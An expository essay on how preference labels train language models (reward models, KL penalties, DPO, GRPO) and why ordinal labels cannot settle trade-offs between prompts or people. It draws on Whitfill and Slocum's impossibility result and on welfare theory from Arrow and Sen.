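# Interpersonal comparison of utilities and trade-offs between prompts in aggregating human preferences for AI systems

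## What preference labels record and how they train a model

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a judgment about whether a change helps one person more than it hurts another. Anyone evaluating a new road or tax needs such judgments, because some people gain and others lose. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they train language models partly on people's judgments of which answer is better, because a round of training often improves responses to some prompts (the messages that users send) and worsens responses to others. Whether the round was worthwhile depends on how much each response matters, measured on a common scale.

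*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer the same three prompts. On one prompt, Model A corrects a dangerous error in medical advice that Model B leaves uncorrected. On the other two, Model B's responses have better spelling and slightly better style. If a person picks the better response to each prompt, Model B wins two to one. But if that person values the medical correction at 100 and each of the other improvements at 0.2, Model A leads by 100 to 0.4. The win count doesn't record these values, and no method that uses only wins can reliably recover them.

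### From a judgment to a trained model

Training on such judgments is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Later work built on the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into a more helpful one called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters, the people who judge responses. The raters first wrote good responses themselves, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on a set of about 13,000 prompts. This gave the developers a decent starting model before they moved on to comparisons.

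In a comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks one response as better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so the user should check. The rater preferred the longer response. The standard method reduces each label to the text of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, in that order.

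Lambert points out in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred response need not be good. It only has to beat the response next to it, and both can be wrong. Some interfaces let raters record how much better one response is, for example on a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points with no tie. But Anthropic's researchers, like most others, reduced the answer to a win or loss before training a reward model on it. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and so many more pairs for the same money, but each pair still records only which response ranked higher.

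The developers then fit a reward model, which is a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. A good deal has to go into that number. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course that accompanies the textbook, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's own psychology and culture. Since raters never report scores, the developers need an assumption that links scores to labels, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model:

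$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 in score means winning about 73% of the time, a lead of 2 means 88%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. (Whether a bigger lead also means that the difference matters more is a separate question.)

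The reward model is fitted by adjusting its scores to make the raters' labels as probable as possible. The loss for each label is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred response and $r_l$ is the score of the rejected one. If the model scores the preferred response 2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the preferred response 2 lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order.

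The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted probability. InstructGPT's developers therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the raters' own written responses averaged zero.

The last step trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The developers adjust it to produce responses with high scores, but they charge it for moving away from the starting model:

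$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \; - \; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big)$$

In this objective, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts, and the inner one is an average over the policy's responses. The term after the minus sign is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. If the starting model gives each of two responses a probability of 50%, and training changes these to 90% and 10%, the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37.

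The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on responses somewhat like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward odd text that happens to score well. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized, and Lambert describes much of the research on RLHF as a study of how to use a "KL budget". The word "budget" fits because penalizing drift is mathematically equivalent to limiting it, as Whitfill and Slocum note.

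If the policy can assign any probabilities, the objective has an exact solution. On each prompt, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of every response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If two responses start at 50% each and one scores 2.2 higher, their probabilities become 90% and 10% when $\beta = 1$, but 75% and 25% when $\beta = 2$.

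Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this solution to drop the separate reward model. They rearranged it to express the score of a response as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Their method, DPO, puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the labels.

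As of 2026, preference training is one of several training stages. The recipes Lambert describes combine it with imitating good responses, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and, more recently, merging several specialist models into one. Developers of the leading models do not publish full details. Outsiders do not know what share of the labels comes from people rather than other AI models, but the arithmetic of training is the same for both.

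The training objective averages scores over prompts, so if a medical prompt and a request for a poem come up equally often, a one-point gain on one counts exactly as much as a one-point gain on the other. Training therefore constantly trades gains on the medical prompt against losses on the poem, even though no rater has weighed one against the other, because each label compares two responses to the same prompt.

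### Ordinal and cardinal scales

Utility here means a number for how good an outcome is by the standard of one person or evaluator. These numbers can carry more or less information, depending on which changes to them would make no difference.

Ordinal information is information about which of two things is better, but not by how much. If a rater's utilities for three responses to a prompt are 0, 1 and 4, and we know only the order of the responses from worst to best, then the square roots 0, 1 and 2 represent that order equally well. So do the results of applying any other increasing function, which is a rule that always turns a larger number into a larger number.

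Cardinal information adds the relative size of the differences. With utilities 0, 1 and 4, the step from the middle response to the best is three times the step from the worst to the middle. Taking square roots loses this ratio, because both steps become 1. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant preserves it. For example, multiplying by 10 and adding 3 gives utilities of 3, 13 and 43, with steps of 10 and 30.

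Everyday temperature scales are cardinal in this sense. Suppose a room warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius while a pan of water warms from 20 to 40. In Fahrenheit, the room warms from 50 to 68 and the pan from 68 to 104, so the rises are 18 and 36 degrees. The pan warms by twice as much as the room on either scale. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. The ratio between two temperatures depends on where the scale has its zero, and Celsius has its zero at the freezing point of water only by convention.

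Adding up utility differences from two separate scales takes one more assumption, called unit comparability. Under this assumption, a utility difference of one means the same for every person, or on every prompt, while the zero points may differ. Celsius and kelvin temperatures are comparable in this way. Their degrees are the same size, so a rise of 5 on one scale can be weighed against a fall of 5 on the other. The readings themselves can't be compared directly because the zeros differ, and 280 kelvin is colder than 10 degrees Celsius.

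If a Fahrenheit thermometer replaces the kelvin one, adding the two changes can give a total with the wrong sign. Someone who adds a rise of 10 degrees Celsius and a fall of 15 degrees Fahrenheit without knowing the units gets minus 5 and concludes that the rooms have cooled on balance. They have warmed, because a fall of 15 degrees Fahrenheit is only about 8 degrees Celsius.

A reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point on each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes neither the labels they predict nor the best policy they lead to, even if the constant differs between prompts. The training objective therefore doesn't need a common zero across prompts, but it does need a common unit because it averages scores over prompts.

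### Comparing across prompts and across people

A preference label compares two responses to one prompt, in the judgment of one rater. It needs no common scale at all.

Comparing models across prompts also requires knowing whether, for a single evaluator, the gain on one prompt outweighs the loss on another. This is the problem in the opening example, and Whitfill and Slocum's whole argument concerns it. They take the preferences to be those of the model's developer and say explicitly that they are not aggregating different people's preferences. They also work out how far the evaluator's utilities can be changed without changing which model is better, assuming that the evaluator's preferences among models are consistent enough for utility to add up over prompts. One can multiply all the utilities by the same positive number and add a different constant for each prompt. But multiplying only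 the medical prompt's utilities by a thousandth reduces the value of the medical correction to 0.1, against 0.4 for style, so Model B becomes the better model.

Comparing utilities across people means judging whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss. Two users might send the same request for an explanation, one hoping for a paragraph and the other for a page. A policy that writes longer responses helps the second user and annoys the first.

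The algebra is the same in both problems. A change in the policy is worth

$$\sum_k w_k \, \Delta u_k$$

where $k$ runs over prompts in one problem and over people in the other, $\Delta u_k$ is the gain or loss on that prompt's or person's own scale, and the weight $w_k$ converts it into a common unit. Let the gain be 3 and the loss 2. With equal weights the change is worth 1, and one should make it. If a unit on the losing side is worth twice as much, the change is worth $3 - 4 = -1$, and one should not. The zero points drop out, and the weights decide everything.

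Weights between prompts and weights between people rest on different evidence. A single evaluator can, at least in principle, compare two models and say which one they would rather have, and that choice reveals how they weigh one prompt against another. The comparison would be slow; Whitfill and Slocum guess that a rater might need weeks to decide between two commercial models. Two different users have no such shared evaluator. Each can report what the longer response is worth to them on their own scale, but the weights between the two users have to come from another source.

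In practice the two problems arise together, because different raters label different prompts. The InstructGPT project divided the comparisons among its whole team of raters but, to save money, collected just one label for most comparisons. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, describe this as the general pattern: each rater sees a small part of the data, few raters see any given item, and nothing guarantees which raters judge which items. Developers want to use these labels to train one reward function that can score any response to any prompt. This presupposes, in Dai and Fleisig's words, that all pairs of prompt and response are "commensurable".

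Suppose Ana labels the medical prompt and Ben labels the two prompts about style. Suppose also that we could estimate how strong their preferences are, and found Ana's much stronger. Medical advice may matter more than style, or Ana may react strongly to everything and would have produced large numbers on Ben's prompts too. The weight on the medical prompt therefore combines a conversion between prompts with a conversion between people, and we can't separate the two using these data.

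A variant of the Bradley-Terry formula that Liu and colleagues discuss gives each rater $i$ a multiplier $c_i$, which describes how closely that rater's choices follow the scores. The probability of preferring $y_1$ becomes $\sigma\big(c_i\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)$. If Ana is the only person who labels the medical prompt, the probabilities of her choices there depend only on the product of her multiplier and the difference in scores. Doubling the multiplier and halving the difference would leave every probability unchanged, so more labels from Ana on that prompt would not separate the two.

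If Ana and Ben both labeled some of the same pairs, and we assume that the same scores lie behind both sets of labels, we could estimate the ratio of their multipliers from those pairs and apply it to the other prompts. A reward model also links prompts through features that their texts share, so multipliers and scores are easier to separate in a real dataset than with one isolated prompt. But that separation depends on the form of the reward model, not on anything a rater reported. The standard method does not attempt the separation and instead assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, with the same scores and the same multiplier.

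The usual data make it hard to check how far off this assumption is. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time, so a different rater would have reversed roughly one label in four, and a dataset with one label per comparison cannot show which ones. The dataset Anthropic released from its early work on helpful and harmless assistants pools labels from about 115 raters and, as *MixDPO* (2026) notes, does not identify who gave each label. By contrast, for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 raters judged each of 500 pairs of responses, ten pairs for each of 50 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same prompt.

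Collecting numerical ratings instead of pairwise choices does not by itself remove the problem. Raters who score responses from 0 to 100 use the scale differently, according to *PEBS* (2026), and a reward model fitted to their pooled ratings represents an average rater who matches none of them.

How to treat such differences depends on the raters' role. If they stand in for the developer, as in Whitfill and Slocum's reading, then a gap between Ana's unit and Ben's is a measurement error that the developer should try to correct. InstructGPT partly fits this picture. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the raters' instructions and answered the raters' questions about hard cases, and they acknowledge that the model reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the raters'. If Ana and Ben instead count in their own right, or stand for groups of users who do, then the exchange rate between their units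 is partly a moral choice, and the developer cannot determine it through better measurement alone.

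## Two models that each win on one prompt

A developer who knows only which response is better on each prompt may be unable to tell which of two models to release. Whitfill and Slocum proved more generally that no training algorithm using only such comparisons can pick the best model for every possible developer and every set of available models. The proof needs just two models that differ on two prompts.

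### Preferences over whole models

The theorem starts from a developer's preferences over models, meaning policies, because the developer has to release one model for all prompts. Given any two models, the developer either prefers one or considers them equally good.

Whitfill and Slocum assume that this preference is complete, meaning that the developer can compare any two models, and transitive, meaning that a developer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They also assume independence and continuity, which concern mixtures of models. A fifty-fifty mixture of two models averages their probabilities on each prompt. Independence means that if one model is better than another, it stays better when we mix both with the same third model in the same proportion. Continuity rules out models so good or so bad that even a tiny share of them in a mixture would decide the comparison.

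Preferences over responses follow from preferences over models. One response to a prompt is better than another if the developer prefers a model with the first response over a model with the second whenever the two models respond identically to every other prompt. A preference label records this judgment for one pair of responses.

### Same labels, different best models

Suppose one prompt asks for the safe dose of a painkiller and another asks for a birthday poem. The "dosage model" gets the dose right and writes a dull poem. The "poem model" gets the dose slightly wrong and writes a charming poem. Their responses to all other prompts are the same, and no other model is available.

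Carla develops a chatbot for a health service. Omar develops one for a greeting-card company, whose customers rarely ask about medicine. Both prefer the right dose to the wrong one and the charming poem to the dull one, but they value these improvements differently:

| | Value of the right dose over the wrong one | Value of the charming poem over the dull one | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 4 | 0.4 | Dosage model |
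| Omar | 0.4 | 4 | Poem model |

When they label pairs of responses, both mark the right dose as better on the dosage prompt and the charming poem as better on the poem prompt. We can also assume that they agree about every pair of responses to every other prompt, so their datasets would be identical even with a million more labels.

An algorithm that receives identical data has to treat Carla and Omar identically. If it returns the dosage model, it fails Omar, and if it returns the poem model, it fails Carla. So no algorithm gets every case right.

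Letting the algorithm return a fifty-fifty mixture would not fix the problem. If we count the worse response to each prompt as zero, the mixture is worth 2.2 to Carla and 2.2 to Omar, although each could have had a model worth 4.

The proof also covers richer feedback than simple comparisons, as long as each judgment stays within one prompt. Carla and Omar could agree that a mediocre poem is exactly as good as an even chance of the charming one or the dull one. That would place the mediocre poem halfway between the other two, which is cardinal information. But we still would not know how much a better poem is worth compared with a correct dose. Choosing between the two models requires both cardinal information within each prompt and unit comparability across prompts. To provide both, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much money an improvement is worth.

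### What the labels leave open

Whitfill and Slocum show that a preference over models satisfies their four assumptions exactly when some reward function $r$ represents it through the sum

$$U(\pi) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that model $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. $U$ is the sum of the model's expected rewards on each prompt, and the model with the larger $U$ counts as better.

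The two-prompt example shows why the values add. Besides the dosage model and the poem model, imagine a model that gets both prompts right and one that gets both wrong. A fifty-fifty mixture of the dosage model and the poem model gives the better response half the time on each prompt. So does a fifty-fifty mixture of the other two. The two mixtures have the same probabilities everywhere, so they are the same policy and must have the same value. The four assumptions also imply that a fifty-fifty mixture is worth the average of its parts. Therefore

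$$U(\text{dosage}) + U(\text{poem}) = U(\text{both right}) + U(\text{both wrong})$$

If getting both wrong is worth zero, then getting both right is worth 4.4 to Carla, the sum of her two separate gains.

This additivity rules out some reasonable preferences. Suppose a developer wants a model to treat two election candidates alike. One even-handed model writes a poem praising whichever candidate a user names, and another declines both requests. A fifty-fifty mixture of these models is the same policy as a fifty-fifty mixture of two lopsided models, one that praises only the first candidate and one that praises only the second. So under the four assumptions, the even-handed models can't be worth more on average than the lopsided ones. A developer who cares about consistency between prompts therefore violates the independence assumption. Dropping that assumption wouldn't help an algorithm that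 uses ordinal labels, though, because it would then have to serve even more kinds of developer.

A second theorem describes how much freedom remains in the choice of $r$. Two reward functions represent the same preference over models exactly when

$$r^{(1)}(x,y) = a\, r^{(2)}(x,y) + b(x)$$

for some common positive multiplier $a$ and some constant $b(x)$ for each prompt. The proof uses mixtures again. If two value functions rank all models the same way, and both average over mixtures, one must be a straight-line function of the other. The slope of that line is $a$. Changing the response to one prompt at a time then shows that whatever difference remains is constant on each prompt.

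The theorem doesn't allow a separate multiplier for each prompt. If we multiply Carla's rewards on the dosage prompt by 0.1 and those on the poem prompt by 10, her gaps become 0.4 and 4. These are the same as Omar's gaps, so the poem model is now better, even though the labels haven't changed.

Some training methods apply a separate multiplier to each prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half the responses sampled for each of Carla's prompts are the better one and half are the worse one. On the dosage prompt, the rewards are 2 above and 2 below their average, so their standard deviation is 2. On the poem prompt, they are 0.2 above and 0.2 below, so it is 0.2. Dividing gives plus and minus 1 on both prompts, which removes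 the tenfold difference between them.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes this effect for reward-model scores: every prompt contributes the same variance to training, however close together its scores were. Leaving out the division improved results where the scores were dense and noisy. The paper's explanation is that the division magnifies noise, so the finding isn't direct evidence about how much prompts matter.

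For tasks with right and wrong answers, the multiplier depends on how often the model succeeds, not on what a correct answer is worth to anyone. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a small gain in success rate gets a multiplier of about 4.6 on a prompt that the model solves 5% or 95% of the time. The same formula gives a multiplier of 2 on a prompt that the model solves half the time.

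### Prompts as states of the world

Decision theorists had already proved the sum formula for choices under uncertainty, so Whitfill and Slocum did not have to prove it from scratch. In decision theory, a person chooses an act, such as a bet, that leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world. A prompt corresponds to a state, a response to an outcome, and a model to an act, because a model fixes a distribution over responses for every possible prompt.

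Decision theorists usually also assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. For language models, this would mean that a given response is worth the same on every prompt, which is false. "Two tablets every six hours" may be a good response to the dosage question but is useless as a birthday poem. Whitfill and Slocum therefore use the version of the theory in which utility depends on the state.

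This version makes it hard to work out a person's beliefs from their choices. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman who thinks her paralyzed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Extra money is worth more to her if he recovers, since they could enjoy it together. Suppose it is worth three times as much. In a small bet on his recovery, she will give a dollar a weight of $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ if he recovers and $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ if he doesn't, so she will bet exactly like someone who thinks recovery has a 25% chance and values money equally either way.

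Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that choices can't identify probability and utility separately. If we double the probability of one state relative to another and halve the utilities in it, every choice stays the same. For prompts, frequency takes the place of probability. Omar's gap of 0.4 on the dosage prompt could mean that 1% of his users ask about doses and each correct answer is worth 40, or that 10% ask and each is worth 4.

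Knowing the product of frequency and value per conversation is enough to choose between models. Omar can also count how often users ask about doses, which nobody can do for the woman's beliefs. If he trains on a representative sample of his users' prompts, common prompts get more weight. He still doesn't know how much a better answer is worth in each conversation, and his preference labels don't measure it.

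### Why training forces trade-offs

The impossibility depends on which models are available. If Carla and Omar could have a model that gets both the dose and the poem right, both would choose it. If the developer can improve the response to each prompt independently and without trade-offs, the best model gives the best response to every prompt. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by any positive number does not change which response is best, so ordinal labels suffice. They also suffice whenever one available model is at least as good as all the others on every prompt.

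The same thing happens with GRPO when answers are graded right or wrong. A model that solves every prompt is optimal with or without the division by the standard deviation. The two versions weight prompts differently during training, which matters if training stops early or if no model can solve every prompt.

In practice, prompts are linked because the same parameters produce the responses to all of them. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of a long response to every prompt. Carla's users value a long response about doses 4 more than a short one, and a short poem 0.4 more than a long one. The expected gain is $4\theta + 0.4(1-\theta)$, which is largest at $\theta = 1$, so every response should be long. With Omar's gaps, the expected gain is $0.4\theta + 4(1-\theta)$, which is largest at $\theta = 0$, so every response should be short.

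A training step on one prompt can change a model's responses to others, even though real models have billions of parameters and can usually distinguish a medical question from a request for a poem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which is about models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula for this effect. After a small step on one prompt, the change in the log-probabilities of responses to another depends on the size of the step, the error on the trained example and a term that links the two prompts through their shared parameters. If the linking term is zero, responses to the second prompt don't change, to a first approximation. If it is large, teaching a model to refuse a question about killing a person can also make it refuse a question about killing a computer process.

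*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares the directions in which different prompts push the parameters. When two prompts push in opposite directions, a small step that raises the success rate on one lowers it on the other. This can happen even between different wordings of one task. In the experiments for the thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the trainable parameters. That figure overstates the conflict, because a single opposing pair is enough for a parameter to count. Overall, the directions for different wordings were more similar than those for different tasks usually are.

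Later training steps may find parameters that suit both prompts, so a conflict during one step doesn't prove that the finished model must be worse on one of them. Limited capacity is a more lasting obstacle. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) describe training as learning which of a model's existing skills to use on each prompt. They call it unrealistic to suppose that a model has a dedicated skill for every possible prompt, or can always tell which skill suits a prompt best. If it can't tell two prompts apart, it must treat them alike, even when they call for different treatment.

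### Spending a KL budget

The penalty for moving away from the starting model creates trade-offs even when a policy can assign any probabilities it likes. Take Carla's two prompts again, and suppose that the starting model gives the better and the worse response a probability of 50% each. In this case, the exact solution of the training objective raises the better response to a probability of

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{reward gap}}{\beta}\right)$$

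where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, the gap of 4 takes the correct dose to about 98%. The gap of 0.4 takes the charming poem only to about 60%.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model is about 0.60 on the dosage prompt and 0.02 on the poem prompt, so the dosage prompt accounts for roughly 97% of the total. Carla's expected reward, summed over the two prompts, is about 1.97 higher than under the starting model.

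Suppose that training treats the two gaps as equal, because both labels record only a win. If the total divergence stays the same, each prompt gets a divergence of about 0.31, and the better response rises to about 87% on both. By Carla's standard this is worth about 1.64, or 17% less than before. If training uses Omar's gaps for Carla's model, the correct dose rises to only 60% while the charming poem rises to 98%, and the gain falls to about 0.59. Training makes the better response more likely on both prompts in all three cases, so the only mistake is in how much it improves each one.

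The trade-off arises because the prompts share one budget. If the developer set a separate limit of 0.31 for each prompt, the better response to each prompt would rise to 87% regardless of the gaps, and the labels would be enough to find this solution. Separate limits remove the need to compare prompts because they fix in advance how much each may change. But Carla would again gain only 1.64.

Weakening the penalty also makes the gaps matter less. At $\beta = 0.1$, even the charming poem reaches 98%, and the correct dose is practically certain. However, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a weak penalty can magnify small errors in the scores into large changes in the policy. If a reward model mistakenly scored the dull poem 0.4 above the charming one, the dull poem would reach 98% instead.

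Multiplying all rewards by 10, which changes the common multiplier $a$ in the uniqueness theorem, doesn't change which model Carla prefers or which model is best within a fixed budget. But with a fixed penalty weight, it has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10. A developer who changes the unit of reward must therefore change the penalty weight in proportion.

### Losses that rise during training

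Whitfill and Slocum tested whether such trade-offs occur in practice by training a model with DPO, which learns directly from preference labels, and tracking its loss on 100 validation examples. The average loss fell, as it should, but on 27% of the examples the loss was higher than at the start, and for some it kept rising throughout training. They conclude that standard training makes trade-offs between prompts without any data on how to make them.

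For a single example, the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. At the start, the policy $\pi$ equals the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, on every example. A higher loss later means that the probability of the preferred response has fallen relative to that of the rejected one. On 27 of the 100 examples, then, training moved the model in the opposite direction from the label.

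This doesn't show that the model's responses to 27% of prompts became less useful. If the preferred response falls from three times as probable as the rejected one to twice as probable, the loss rises even though the model still favors the preferred response. The model may also rarely write either response, and its usual response may have improved. The loss also doesn't measure stakes, since the same change in relative probability raises it equally whether the rejected response recommends a dangerous dose or is a dull poem.

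The labels may also be wrong. Raters often disagree, so a model that learns what most of them prefer will show a rising loss wherever a label came from a dissenter. And because the examples came from a validation set, some increases may reflect a failure to generalize rather than a trade-off for gains on another prompt. To show that the gains caused the losses, one would have to compare this run with a second one that left out some of the competing prompts. With only 100 examples, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 19% to 36% for the share whose loss rose. The run does show that average loss can fall while loss rises on many examples, as one would expect if prompts compete.

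### How far the theorem reaches

The impossibility theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out an algorithm that succeeds for every possible developer, but it doesn't measure how often ordinal labels lead to the wrong model or how much is lost when they do. An algorithm can also use the text of the prompts. It might predict that doses matter more than poems, which would be right for most developers. A sensible prediction of this kind could remove much of the harm in practice, but the theorem still holds because Omar is a possible developer and his labels are the same as Carla's.

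The theorem also assumes noiseless labels, so the same pair of responses always gets the same label. If raters are less consistent when their preference is weak, repeated labels could carry some information about its strength.

Carla and Omar are two possible versions of the single developer whose preference Whitfill and Slocum have in mind, and the algorithm has no information about which one is the actual developer. One more fact, such as how much Carla values a correct dose compared with a charming poem, would settle which model suits her. If Carla and Omar were instead two people who had to share a model, even both rows of the table would not settle the choice, because multiplying either person's whole row by any positive number would leave all of that person's choices unchanged.

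## How welfare theory weighs one person's gain against another's loss

Long before language models existed, economists and philosophers studied how to choose one outcome that a group of people must share. In their standard case, a planner ranks social states by how well off each person would be in each. A social state is a complete description of everything that matters to a society.

Take a town council with money for one project. Maya has no doctor nearby, and Jonas has a long walk to work. A bus line would help only Jonas and a clinic would help only Maya, while a swimming pool would be of some use to both. Their utilities are:

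| | Maya | Jonas | Sum | Worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus line | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Clinic | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Pool | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

If the council adds up utilities, it will choose the bus line, because Jonas would lose 4 if it built the clinic instead and Maya would gain only 3. That reasoning compares differences in utility. If the council considers only whoever is worse off, it compares levels instead and will choose the clinic, because Maya's utility with the bus line is 1, lower than either person's would be with the clinic. Whether the council may use either rule depends on whether such comparisons between Maya's numbers and Jonas's mean anything.

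### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow assumed that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning. In his framework, a planner knows only how each person ranks the options. If Maya ranks a clinic first, a pool second and a bus line third, and Jonas ranks them in reverse, the planner can't tell from the rankings which of them has more at stake.

Arrow wanted a method that turns any combination of individual preference orderings into one complete and transitive ranking for society. If everyone prefers one state to another, the method should rank it higher. The ranking of two states should depend only on how people rank those two. No one should be a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences society adopts whatever the others want. Arrow proved that no method meets all these conditions when there are at least two people and at least three states.

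According to List's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". The economist Amartya Sen instead concluded from Arrow's theorem that preference orderings contain too little information for a planner to judge welfare.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, state the theorem in terms of utilities, which makes Arrow's assumption about information explicit. The planner receives numbers like those in the table but must give the same ranking after any change that preserves their information. Under Arrow's assumption, such changes include applying any increasing function to Maya's numbers and a different one to Jonas's.

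Blackorby and Bossert also assume that two states are equally good if each person is equally well off in both, and that the ranking of two states depends only on people's utilities in those two. If the method must also work for all possible utilities, the planner only has to rank lists of numbers, such as (1, 9) for the bus line and (4, 5) for the clinic. Any continuous ranking that counts a gain for everyone as an improvement must then follow one person's utility and ignore everyone else's.

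With two people, the proof is short. Suppose the council prefers (1, 9) to (4, 5), siding with Jonas. In another conflict, the options are (0, 1) and (1,000, 0.999). One increasing function turns Maya's 1 and 4 into 0 and 1,000, and another turns Jonas's 9 and 5 into 1 and 0.999. Under Arrow's assumption, these changes can't affect the council's choice, so it must side with Jonas again. Such functions exist for every conflict between the two, so the council always sides with Jonas, which makes him a dictator. If the council had preferred the clinic, Maya would be the dictator.

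The council can't call the two projects equally good either. The same reasoning would then make (1, 9) exactly as good as (5, 6). So (5, 6) would be exactly as good as (4, 5), although both people are better off with (5, 6).

### Why cardinal utilities are not enough

Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal information about each person doesn't help the council if the units of different people remain incomparable. Even if the council knows, for example, that Maya's gain in going from the pool to the clinic is twice her gain in going from the bus line to the pool, the only possible rules are still dictatorships.

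Cardinal utilities without comparison allow fewer changes to the numbers: each person's can only be multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, both chosen separately for that person. But the proof above compares only two states at a time, so it uses just two numbers per person, and these two operations can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. Multiplying by 1,000/3 and subtracting 1,000/3 turns Maya's 1 and 4 into 0 and 1,000. Dividing by 4,000 and adding 0.99775 turns Jonas's 9 and 5 into 1 and 0.999. The council therefore still has to side with Jonas in the second conflict.

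This argument depends on the condition that only utilities in the two states matter. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, point out that Arrow's original condition was stronger, because it also allowed the planner to use only people's orderings of the two states. The weaker condition is enough for Sen's result. A planner who drops this weaker condition can use other states to fix each person's scale, for example by setting everyone's worst state to 0 and best state to 1.

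### What each kind of comparison permits

A planner who keeps the condition needs some way to compare people. The possible assumptions differ in which changes to the numbers they treat as making no difference:

| Assumption | Changes that make no difference | Rules it permits, besides dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | A separate increasing function for each person | None |
| Cardinal, no comparison | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | None |
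| Level comparability | One increasing function for everyone | Follow the worst-off person, the best-off person or another fixed rank |
| Unit comparability | One multiplier for everyone, a separate constant for each person | Add up utilities, with or without weights |
| Full comparability | One multiplier and one constant for everyone | Both of the above, and rules that combine them |

Under level comparability, the council can take the square root of every number in the table. The bus line becomes (1, 3) and the clinic about (2, 2.24). Maya with the bus line is still the worst-off person, so a rule that puts the worst-off first still selects the clinic. But the sums change from 10 for the bus line and 9 for the clinic to 4 and about 4.24, so adding now favors the clinic instead of the bus line. The result of adding therefore depends on information that level comparability treats as meaningless.

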